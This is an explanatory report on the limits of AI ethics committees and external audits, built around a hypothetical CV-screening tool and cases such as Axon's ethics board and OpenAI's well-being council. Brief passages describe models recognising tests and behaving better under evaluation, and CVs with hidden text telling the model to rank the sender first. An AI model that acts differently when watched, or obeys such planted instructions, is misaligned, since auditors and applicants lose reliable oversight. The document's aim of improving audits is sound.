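# What ethics committees and external audits can and cannot show about commercial AI systems

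## Ethics review, external audit and the claims each can support

In an ethics review of a commercial artificial intelligence (AI) system, a committee inside or outside the company judges whether a project or product is acceptable, usually from documents and discussion. In an external audit, a body that neither built nor sells the system examines it, or the company behind it, against stated criteria. Customers, insurers, investors and regulators ask for these checks because they must rely on products whose workings they cannot inspect themselves.

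Auditing has a long history in finance and is routine for aircraft makers, but it is recent for AI. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites an investigation by ProPublica, an American news organisation, into COMPAS, a program that estimates for US courts whether a defendant will reoffend. The reporters found bias against defendants of colour. Legislators have since taken up AI auditing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists an Illinois law that requires large developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028, and a Californian scheme for designating the organisations that check AI systems.

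### Review, evaluation, verification and audit

A retailer receives more job applications than its recruiters can read, so it buys a screening tool from a software vendor. The tool scores each CV and passes the top fifth to a recruiter. It is built on a language model (the kind of AI that reads and writes text), which the vendor pays a large AI company to use. The vendor adds its own instructions, a scoring scheme and a link to the retailer's applicant database. The AI company is the developer of the model, the vendor is the developer of the tool, and the retailer is the deployer, the party that uses the tool on people.

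An ethics committee asks whether anyone should build or sell a product. For a CV-screening tool, it might ask whether software should reject four in five applicants before a person has read their applications, and whether the vendor should sell to employers who will not tell applicants about the tool. These are value judgements, and the committee makes them from a description of the product. Its minutes can show that someone raised the right objections and that the committee weighed them, but not how the tool scores an actual CV.

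To learn how an AI system behaves, someone has to run it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check the companies that build the most capable models. It uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it. Feeding 3,000 CVs to the screening tool and recording the scores is an evaluation in this sense. The result shows how the tool behaved, but includes no judgement about whether that behaviour is acceptable.

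Verification, as Brundage and colleagues use the term, is the narrower task of confirming that a specific claim, commitment or property is true. If the vendor's brochure promises that the tool deletes every CV after 90 days, a verifier checks the storage system and the deletion logs and reports whether it does. The ethics committee has to judge whether 90 days is an acceptable limit. A vendor can also pass verification on many promises that nobody needed it to make.

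An audit draws on both kinds of work and adds a yardstick. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria; the wording appears in ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency. A companion entry from ERA adds that the people who do the work must not be responsible for the thing under audit. For the screening tool, one criterion might set the lowest acceptable selection rate for women relative to men. (New York City's rules for hiring tools prescribe which rates an auditor must compare.)

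External audits often lack criteria to judge a model against. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the leading developers' industry body, acknowledges that technical standards for testing the most advanced models' capabilities do not yet exist. An outside expert can still evaluate a model well without such standards, but calling that evaluation an audit implies that the model met a standard, and readers should ask which one.

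Under the ISO definition, an internal audit is one that an organisation conducts itself or that an outside party conducts on its behalf, so an audit by a consultancy can still be internal. An external audit is conducted by a second party, typically a customer (such as a retailer inspecting its vendor), or by a third party with no stake in the sale. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders give internal audits little credence, partly because companies carry them out in different ways and rarely publish the results. However, internal teams know the system far better than outside auditors do. The Frontier Model Forum relies on this point when it describes outside assessment as a complement to internal processes rather than a replacement for them, a position that is also convenient for developers.

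The Forum's report also distinguishes three jobs that a company may give to outsiders. They may confirm the developer's own tests by rerunning them or checking the reasoning. They may test the same safety claim with methods they choose themselves. Or they may provide expertise and extra staff during a busy period, which the report calls supplementation and which involves little checking of the company's claims. A press release stating that "third parties tested the model" could describe any of the three.

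### Who holds the evidence about a hiring tool

The buyer of a review or audit usually worries about three kinds of failure. *Bias* means that the tool gives members of one group worse outcomes than equally suitable members of another. Detecting it usually requires comparing decisions about many applicants. A *leak* is the disclosure of personal or confidential data to someone with no right to it, such as one applicant's home address appearing in a letter to another, or a passage of private text that the model memorised in training. A single output can prove a leak. *Misuse* means that a customer uses the product for a harmful or forbidden purpose. If a manager asks the screening tool to pick out applicants likely to join a union, the evidence of misuse is in the request, since the software may work flawlessly.

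Different parties hold the evidence for each of these.

| Party | What it holds | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| AI company (developer of the model) | Training data, the model's internals, its own test results, the schedule of updates | The vendor's scoring scheme; who gets the job |
| Vendor (developer of the tool) | Instructions to the model, scoring scheme, usage logs | The model's training data and internals |
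| Retailer (deployer) | Applications, scores, hiring decisions, what its managers do with the tool | How the tool arrives at a score |
| Auditor | Whatever a contract or a law opens up | The rest |
| Applicant | One CV and one rejection | The score, other applicants' results, sometimes the fact that software took part |

The applicant, who bears the harm, is the worst placed to detect it, and the retailer is not much better placed. Kalkar and colleagues observe that the companies that build the models hold most of the data, logs and model access that an evaluation needs. The organisations that deploy the models have the greatest need for tests in their own setting, but they rarely get that information. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a firm like the vendor is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. An auditor could establish that the vendor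 stores CVs safely without knowing whether the purchased model will output somebody's medical history.

How much an auditor can find out depends on the form of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) sets out terms that are now common. With *black-box access*, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With *white-box access*, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the numbers it computes for each input), and can train the model further. *Outside-the-box access* is separate and covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results. An auditor may have extensive outside-the-box access but no access to the model itself, or the reverse.

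Even black-box access lets an auditor submit the same CV to a system a thousand times, changing only the name, which no auditor can do with a human recruiter. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum for any audit because it produces concrete evidence about the particular system. The paper also calls the results guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, but that holds only if the auditor has the version that customers use and the model behaves the same way under test as it does in use.

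### Scope, and when a finding lapses

The scope of a finding is the version, use, population, period and question to which it applies. A properly scoped finding about the screening tool would specify the releases of the tool and its underlying model, the kind of job, the language of the CVs, the country, and the months in which the auditor ran the tests. No audit can support the claim "the tool is fair", because it has no scope.

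The evaluation boundary, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, covers the version and its material integrations, the permitted and excluded uses, the operators and the people affected, the data going in and out, the human checks around the system, and whatever the assessor left out. They recommend attaching a finding to a defined service or decision process, never to a developer, model family or brand. In one of their examples, which fits the case here, the same model may screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening needs independent verification. The retailer could learn nothing about the screening of its applicants from a clean result on the email product.

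By the same reasoning, a finding lapses when the model or anything connected to it changes. If the AI company replaces the model in May, an audit from April describes a product that is no longer on sale, even if the vendor has not changed its own software. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want "living assessments, not stale PDFs". They propose that findings carry explicit conditions and expire automatically when those conditions fail.

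*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT across successive models. For the typical category, the rate changed more during the life of one model than from one model to the next. The researchers caution that OpenAI had been adjusting the product in the meantime, including the standing instructions placed before every conversation, so they cannot separate the effect of those changes from shifts in what users asked. The cause hardly matters to an auditor, because in either case the failure rate changed while the product kept the same name.

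### How many published audits cover the whole product

In a tool like the vendor's, failures that tests of the model alone would miss are most likely to occur where components connect. Failures in how software, aircraft and crew training fitted together contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes that killed 346 people, even though the aviation industry already had dedicated audits for such connections. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for the AI equivalent of these audits, which they call a system integration audit, in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. The paper is a scoping review, which maps what a literature contains without pooling its results. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58.

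Of those 58 documents, 38 (65.5%) propose or conceptualise an approach rather than apply an existing one. Most lack an external, independent auditor. Davis and colleagues give no exact count, but report that nearly 75% rely on an internal approach. More than half do not specify who the auditor is, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Most of this literature therefore lacks the independence or criteria in the ISO definition, or both, and the reviewers conclude that the work looks more like evaluation than formal audit.

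One audit of a melanoma classifier was presented as covering the system but reported only measures of the model. In an audit of Pymetrics, a hiring platform, the auditors examined only one product because they could not get access to the others, and they disclosed this limit, as they should. About seven of the documents (12.1%) concern hiring. When a general-purpose model was part of another company's product, the supplier and the integrator rarely worked together to trace the whole chain. The integrator judged the model indirectly, by monitoring its own product.

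The review's search ended in November 2024, before much of the recent activity, and covered mainly academic databases, so it misses unpublished commercial audits. The review describes what researchers have written about auditing and does not measure what auditors do for paying clients.

### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose the auditor of the screening tool does everything well. She runs 3,000 independent tests for leaks, and the tool never reveals another applicant's data. How safe is the tool?

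Call the unknown probability of a leak on any one use *p*. The chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is the failure rate *p* at which the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is 0.05. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

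The bound for 3,000 clean tests is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends turning test results into operational risk by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses, which gives the expected number of failures. A rate of 0.1% over 10 million uses gives 10,000 expected leaks. The true figure may be far lower, even zero, but the tests do not rule out 10,000. The auditor would need 30 million clean tests to lower the bound to one expected leak in 10 million uses.

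Drug researchers have used the rule for decades. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical evidence, advises readers who see the phrase "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how many patients took part, for how long, and how thorough the search for harm was. The last question also applies to tests of AI systems, since a test that looks only for names will miss a leaked phone number. The rule applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, but the bound is looser because subgroups are smaller. If only 150 of the 3,000 test CVs came from applicants who disclosed a disability, the bound for them is 2%.

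Clean results still have value, as Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, which works out which claims they can support. (Red-team tests are deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave.) A system that fails once in 100 tries would pass 299 tests in a row less than one time in twenty, so 299 tests are enough to detect a failure rate that high with reasonable confidence. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, well above that number. But a system that fails once in 1,000 tries would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. Short test suites can therefore support claims about common failures but provide very little evidence about rare ones. Bias requires a different calculation because the auditor has to compare two rates, which generally takes more data than putting an upper limit on one.

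The rule assumes independent tests, but test-writers seldom produce them because they write a few dozen templates and vary the details. If the 3,000 CVs came from 120 templates with 25 variants each, and results within a template correlated even weakly, at 0.1, the standard correction in Kaur's paper would divide the sample by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4. That would leave the equivalent of about 880 independent tests and raise the bound from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%, or 34,000 leaks in 10 million uses. Kaur calls this correction a first approximation, but there is no doubt that such correlation raises the bound.

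Reports often omit the information readers need to make the adjustment. In one case that Kaur examines, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 test prompts and disclosed that its Claude 2 model had given a response worse than a standard refusal on four of the prompts. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced such a response from this disclosure, but not the share of all responses that were worse than a refusal, which is the rate a user would encounter.

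Auditors may be able to learn more from the same number of tests by estimating how likely each question is to produce a dangerous answer. A model's answer to a fixed question varies from run to run, so a question that looks harmless after one try may draw out a dangerous answer once in 10,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimated that probability for each test question, fitted a curve to the highest values and extended it. Using 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of their misuse forecasts. That is a real gain over counting failures, but most of the experiments read the probabilities directly from the model, which black-box access may not allow. The forecasts also depend on the test questions coming from the same source as the real ones.

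The rule of three depends on the same assumption, which is the harder one to satisfy. Kaur argues that if failures cluster among inputs that the tests hardly touch, a clean run puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Suppose the auditor's 3,000 CVs are tidy, typed and in English. Real applicants also send photographs of paper, CVs in two languages, and files with hidden text instructing the model to rank the sender first. If the tool leaks only when a CV contains hidden text, the auditor could test 3 million tidy CVs without detecting the leak.

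Kaur also used a score for similarity of wording to compare two public test sets with some 9,000 real user queries. Prompts within a test set scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the user queries. The queries came from everyday use and did not include deliberate attacks, which such tests may resemble much more closely.

Models can also often distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into these two categories, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Evaluation awareness, the term for a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use.

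To address this, they took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off before the model's reply, had the new model write that reply, and counted the misbehaviour. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour later changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, against 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the same categories. Its forecasts of actual rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model, and the worst was too low by a factor of 21. The method can also miss rare disasters, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

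An outsider can attempt the same thing with public data. When the team used WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used OpenAI's own recent records. But WildChat contains only chats, so an auditor who wants realistic tests for a hiring tool has to ask the vendor or the retailer for past job applications.

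## Putting a product before an ethics committee

An ethics committee usually reviews a product before an auditor does, often while it is still a proposal with nothing to test. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of practices for organisations that build AI, describes the usual arrangement, in which the project team submits a proposal and the committee comments on it, decides whether to approve the project and monitors it afterwards. Adobe and Sony have set up such committees. The arrangement can fail if the team never submits the product or describes it misleadingly, or if the company ignores the committee's decision or later changes the product without telling anyone.

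### What triggers a review

US law requires ethics review for many studies of people, but the vendor could build and sell its CV-screening tool without it. The main regulation, the Common Rule, grew out of research scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. A notice in the Federal Register (2022) lists its basic requirements: informed consent, a written assurance that the institution will comply, and review by an institutional review board (IRB), a panel that checks research proposals for harm to participants. These requirements apply to research that a federal agency conducts or supports, so they don't cover a company that pays for its own experiments.

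The rule also defines a human subject narrowly. According to Health Information & the Law, a legal reference site, the term covers people whose data a researcher obtains through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable information the researcher obtains when they expect it to stay private. A developer that trains a model on public web pages may well obtain neither kind of data.

This definition leaves out many of the people whom data science can harm, as Metcalf and Crawford (2016) argue in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* The rule is based on the assumption that public data poses little new risk, so it applies according to how researchers obtained the data, not what they do with it afterwards. In 2013 New York City's taxi regulator released records of 173 million rides, with the drivers' identification numbers disguised. Outsiders quickly undid the disguise, which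 exposed drivers' incomes and let researchers infer their home addresses without speaking to them. One researcher showed how to use the same records to guess which drivers were devout Muslims, by looking for those who stopped at prayer times. Metcalf and Crawford were criticising a 2015 draft revision of the Common Rule, which would have removed most work on public data from review altogether. The government issued the final revision in January 2017, after their article appeared.

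An experiment at Facebook made the gap notorious in 2014. The company had altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether emotions spread from one person to another, and it published the results with an academic from Cornell University. Cornell's IRB approved his part because the data already existed when he joined, so he had not intervened in anyone's life. Facebook needed no approval for the intervention itself because it was a private organisation using its own funds, as Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014) explains. Many universities extend the Common Rule to all their research on people, whoever pays for it, but that made no difference here. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics mainly complained that users had consented to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms of service and that no third party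 had meaningfully reviewed the study.

Metcalf and Crawford discuss Michelle Meyer's defence of such experiments. She replied that critics had questioned the altered feed but forgotten to question the ordinary one, an oversight she calls the "A/B illusion", after tests that compare version A of a product with version B. Metcalf and Crawford accept that medical research rules fit such tests badly, but they want enforceable rules of some kind. Meyer's point still matters to a company setting up a committee, because if the committee reviews only new features, it will never examine the scoring scheme that the vendor has used for three years.

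IRBs also do little to assess effects on society. Under federal guidance, they are supposed to disregard the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A university could test the CV tool on consenting volunteers, and its IRB would have no reason to consider what would happen to job-seekers if every large retailer bought the same tool.

Stanford University created a second kind of review, the Ethics and Society Review, to cover such questions. It considers harm to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe its first year. A Stanford institute that funds AI research withholds grants until applicants complete the review. The organisers wanted a compulsory process because checklists and drop-in sessions reach only the researchers who already care. They suggest that companies could tie a review to other resources, such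 as permission to hire. The vendor might assign no engineers to a new scoring feature until the committee had replied, so that the committee would see the feature while it was still easy to change.

### What the committee reads and asks

Applicants to the Stanford programme write a statement of one to several pages. They describe the project's main risks, set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies these principles. The organisers added the last two requirements because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. A company's product team has at least as much reason to argue that risks are unlikely, so its committee should also ask what the team will change to reduce them.

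At least two academics read each proposal, one from the project's own field and one from another. Each reader scores their concern from 1 to 5 and writes comments. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that worry its members most and sends some back to the applicants for a reply.

An ethics panel can identify some of an AI product's risks from a written proposal alone. When one panel reviewed a proposal for AI tutors, it asked what would happen if the researchers trained the system to keep students engaged over the long term. Such a system might do best by concentrating on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglecting those likely to drop out, who are often poorer. The panel also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. It could see the first risk from the training target and the second from the tutors' purpose. The team responded by promising to design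 for a classroom with a teacher present, test the tutor with diverse groups and work with experts in educational equity.

The vendor's committee can likewise foresee that rewarding unbroken employment in a scoring scheme will probably count against mothers, and judge whether an employer has any good reason to do so. It needs an evaluation to tell how large the effect will be.

A committee also cannot easily discover what the company has left out. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) points out that an external board depends on public information and whatever the company chooses to share. It warns that a company may, intentionally or not, withhold information, overstate it, deliver it late or bury it in a long document. For example, if the vendor's proposal says the tool ignores applicants' photographs but an engineer has let the model read them, the committee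 will base its approval on a false description.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that boards combine several sources and cross-check what matters. Members can request documents, get to know a few trusted employees, and read what internal auditors and outside assessors have found. All of this takes time that part-time members may not have. It also works best when the members already suspect something, since they have to know which document to request. (Employees who know of a problem may come forward, but that route has difficulties of its own.)

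A committee can make risk assessment worse, because the vendor's engineers may assess risks less thoroughly if they believe the committee is doing it. Schuett and colleagues consider this a particular danger when the committee can do no more than a sanity check, and they advise companies to state clearly what the committee does and does not examine.

### Whether the committee can stop a launch

Few ethics committees can make binding decisions. At Stanford, the institute kept the final decision on funding, and the review eventually supported all 41 proposals in its first year, although at least one panel member wanted to veto several. Schuett and colleagues knew of only one company board with that power, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta on what may appear on Facebook and Instagram but not on product launches.

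| Board | Task | What it could see | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external advisory council (2019), 8 members | Advise on advanced technology | Nothing, since Google closed it within about a week | Advice and a planned public report |
| Axon's AI ethics board (until 2022), 11 or 12 members by different accounts | Advise on policing products | Products still in planning, which Axon had promised to discuss with it | Advice and public reports |
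| OpenAI's well-being council (since 2025), 8 members | Advise on healthy use of ChatGPT and the video app Sora | Current work, through meetings with OpenAI's teams | Advice |
| Meta's Oversight Board, 22 members | Rule on content decisions | Cases that it selects | Binding on content |

Google's council, which was to meet four times a year, failed because of its membership. Two of the eight appointees were controversial enough to provoke internal petitions for their removal, and a third, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. Schuett and colleagues conclude that the first appointments can decide whether a board survives, and they suggest that a special formation committee with enough time and expertise choose the first members.

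Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, had an ethics board that was effective for several years. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool that collected data from social media. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a narrow trial of a Taser-armed drone, which police would have used only when it might save them from firing a gun. The board had studied the idea for more than a year, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). A few weeks after the vote, following the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive Rick Smith announced plans to station such drones in schools and other public places, linked to constant camera surveillance. The board had never considered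 that use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, had begged Smith to consult the board first, as the board's operating principles required.

Nine members resigned on 6 June 2022, four days after the announcement. Axon said the same day that it was pausing the project, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The vote had not stopped Smith, but the pause came within hours of the public resignations and the outcry around them. Members can resign only once, however, and the company then chooses their replacements. An Axon executive heads the company's new advisory council, which reviews "a limited number of products per year".

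OpenAI gave its advisers a similarly soft mandate. It introduced the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, after consulting several of the members informally. According to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, the council advises on product, research and policy decisions, but the company remains accountable for its choices. This can reassure readers that OpenAI will not blame its advisers for its decisions, but it also means that OpenAI may overrule them.

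On the day OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults, and he had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. All eight council members reportedly objected, but OpenAI continued working on the feature. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which relays reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, gives two of their objections, that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly find a way to access the feature.

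At one point OpenAI's age check was classifying about 12% of minors as adults, which would have let them through. The advisers had foreseen the problem, but OpenAI would have needed a figure like this to decide whether a better age check could solve it or whether to drop the feature.

In March 2026 OpenAI put the adult mode on hold indefinitely. The council had argued for this outcome, but OpenAI acted only after people with more power over the company had objected too, so it is hard to say how much the council contributed. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists the advisers among those who pushed back. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive. According to Android Authority, investors reportedly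 thought the commercial gain was small for the risk, and OpenAI wanted time to research the effects of sexually explicit chats. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) noted that the feature still had no launch date in September 2026.

Advisers also lack the legal powers of a regulator. DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent, appointed a panel of independent reviewers for its health division in 2016. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test a kidney-alert app. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, who enforces UK data protection law, found that the trust had broken that law in doing so. The reviewers could criticise the arrangement in public, but only the Commissioner could officially find it unlawful and require the trust to correct it.

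### After the decision

Research ethics boards do limited follow-up. Researchers must submit an amendment if they change a study's design, and approvals expire after a fixed period, such as three years. Stanford's organisers planned a similar check, a short update in each project's annual report to the funder. Such updates rely on researchers to report their own departures from the plan.

A follow-up that ends with the project may also stop too early. One Stanford team proposed a sensor that would detect stress in people at work, and acknowledged that oppressive employers might use it for surveillance. When the panel asked what the researchers would do about this, they described how they would protect their own data, but not what they could do during the research about the risks after someone commercialised the device. The panel accepted a promise to explain the sensor's privacy features,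 and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. That may influence other engineers, but it would not bind a company that later sold a stress sensor without those features.

A committee's advice may need to last for years. In 2019 Axon gave up facial recognition for its body cameras on its ethics board's recommendation. In December 2025, Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) announced a trial of body cameras with the technology in Edmonton, Canada, in partnership with Axon. Friedman, the board's former chair, told the Associated Press that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting. Smith replied that the trial was "early-stage field research" and not a product launch, the Daily Herald reported. By then the board that had given the original advice no longer existed. An approval or refusal therefore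 needs to state in writing what would reopen it, and that condition should cover field research as well as launches, because a company could otherwise avoid review by describing a trial as research.

Outside groups sometimes test AI products themselves. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, an American child safety group, tested OpenAI's product for teenagers extensively and found that it failed in five key areas. OpenAI's council includes specialists in young people's development, but their advice cannot replace such tests.

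### Choices in setting up a committee

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of a board into five parts: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources. They wrote for companies that build the most capable models, but a smaller vendor faces most of the same trade-offs.

The board's responsibilities need to be settled first because they determine how much time and skill its members need. A board might interpret the company's ethics principles, advise its directors, oversee releases or support risk assessments. It might also review the company's whole system of risk management, but that takes expertise most ethics board members lack and more hours than a part-time board can give. Axon paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, with two official meetings a year. A board on these terms can advise on a few planned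 products but can hardly check every release.

Choosing between an internal and an external ethics board involves a tradeoff between access to information and independence. An internal board, made up of employees, gets information more easily and understands how the company works. But management can disband it, and members who argue for unwelcome measures have little protection. An external board is a separate legal entity with a contract, so the company can agree in advance to be bound by its decisions. Even then, the company can refuse to comply and pay the contractual penalty. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept such a board.

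The vendor could choose a middle option that the paper describes, in which the company's directors can override the ethics committee, but only by the same majority as the committee's vote. If five of six committee members voted to delay the screening tool, five-sixths of the directors would have to vote to release it. A narrowly divided committee would therefore be easier to override than a nearly unanimous one. Under this rule, after Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against the drone trial, two-thirds of the company's directors would have had to vote for the trial to proceed.

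Rules that look like formalities can determine whether a committee works. If the quorum or required majority is too high, the committee may be unable to adopt any decision. If only the company can call special meetings, the committee cannot respond to an emergency that the company does not want to discuss. Schuett and colleagues also want members to be protected from removal for what they decide, and they favour letting committees choose their own future members.

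The committee's funding also needs protection, because a company that pays its board directly can use the payments as leverage. Meta funds a trust several years in advance, and the trust pays for the Oversight Board, which has a budget of about $20 million a year. Few vendors could afford that, but a small one could still pay its committee's fees for a full term at the start.

The evidence behind this advice is thin. Schuett and colleagues reason from a handful of boards, most of them at very large companies, and do not measure whether some board designs reduce harm more than others. They present a board as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates work done elsewhere in the company, and they stress that the willingness of its members matters more than its formal structure.

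Research on companies' ethics staff still gives a reason to care about formal powers. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a qualitative study of AI ethics workers, found that company policies on ethics did not match practice or results, and that products and their performance measures took priority. With little formal structure to support them, ethics workers had to rely on personal influence, often at high personal risk, which could be especially acute for people from marginalised backgrounds. An outside committee may give such a company sound advice and still depend on one employee with no authority to get it carried out. Its members should ask who that person is and what happens when a product manager says no. A qualitative study can explain how good policies fail to take effect, but it cannot measure the share of companies where this happens.

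### Ethics washing and unseen influence

Critics call it ethics washing when a company uses principles or committees mainly for public relations. They could point to Axon after the resignations there. The Markup found in 2023 that Axon appeared to have removed its former board's recommendations and reports from its website, and that the new council had published no reports there. Max Isaacs, a lawyer who had worked with the old board, objected to relying on companies to set up such bodies. Ryan Calo, a former member, said that "law needs to be a backstop", because business interests can easily override ethics that nobody can enforce.

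Defenders reply that committees do their best work early and in private, when a team drops an idea or redesigns a feature, so the public hears about resignations but not about abandoned products. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) reports that individual advisers helped the company choose which parental controls to build first in ChatGPT and how to notify parents when a teenager is in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) also credits the council with a part in a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. These are real changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people use, though OpenAI is describing its own advisers and has reason to present them as useful. The advice also concerned how to build features that OpenAI already wanted, which is easier to accept than advice not to build them.

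The best data on the influence of early review come from Stanford. In the first year, the panel there reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the small ones for at least one more round. On 26 of the small proposals, panel members raised an ethical issue that the applicants had not mentioned. When Bernstein and colleagues later surveyed the researchers with small grants, 58% said that the review had influenced the design of their project, including 67% of those asked to revise. All of them were willing to go through it again, although 37% of those not asked to revise would do so only if they had to.

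These are the researchers' own opinions. People from 12 of the 35 projects did not answer the survey, and the holders of the six large grants were not part of it. The team had no comparison group and no record of what the researchers thought or planned beforehand. A few researchers had applied to the programme because it included an ethics review, so they were probably more inclined than most to find it useful. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a specific change they had made, one of whom had rebuilt the project around privacy. Another six expected the review to shape projects that had barely begun, but nobody has reported whether it did.

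In the interviews, one engineer also described colleagues who spent two hours thinking of bad uses for their technology because they did not want to embarrass themselves in front of the panel. A count of the panel's interventions would miss this effect. Defenders of company committees have this sort of influence in mind, and it is plausible that product teams behave the same way. But a vendor may have promised a customer the feature by a set date, so it could lose more by changing direction than an academic with a small grant would.

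The critics and the defenders can both be right about the same committee. Axon's board kept facial recognition off body cameras for years, and then could not get the company to consult it about armed drones. To judge what kind of influence a committee has, an outsider needs a dated list of what it advised against, what the company did next and why. Without such a list, a company can claim that the committee has great influence behind the scenes, and nobody can contradict it. Axon's board published annual reports, which is partly why its record is so well known, but it kept them on Axon's website. A new committee should secure the right to publish its advice somewhere the company cannot delete it.

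## Choosing and paying the auditor

The vendor of the CV-screening tool wants an outside audit to show its customers. It will normally choose and pay the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the vendor. Accountants, credit-rating agencies and pollution auditors have long worked on the same terms. Their record is better evidence of the effect of those terms than AI audits are, because hardly anyone has checked a paid AI audit against a second one.

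### How a vendor buys an audit

According to BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside ordinary financial audits, allows a product's owner, a regulator or another third party to commission an audit. (BABL AI sells AI audits, so it gains if more companies buy them.) In practice the owner usually commissions the work, much as Facebook chose and paid the firm that assessed its privacy programme under a settlement with a US regulator.

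The vendor might ask three firms for proposals. Each firm describes its tests and quotes a price, and the vendor can pick whichever seems least likely to find problems. The two sides then agree on the scope. If the vendor knows that its tool handles CVs from career changers badly, it can submit only the version for school leavers. The fee also limits the work, since an auditor on a small fixed fee will run 300 test CVs where 3,000 would be better. The contract also sets who sees the draft, who may publish it and when the last payment is due. A vendor that pays only on accepting the final report can withhold payment until the auditor softens the wording.

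Auditors also face pressures from outside the contract. Audit findings lapse whenever the tool changes, so the vendor will soon need another audit, and the auditor would like to be hired for it. The audit firm may have a consulting arm that hopes to install the tool for large employers, which would pay far more than the audit. An individual expert may own shares in the vendor.

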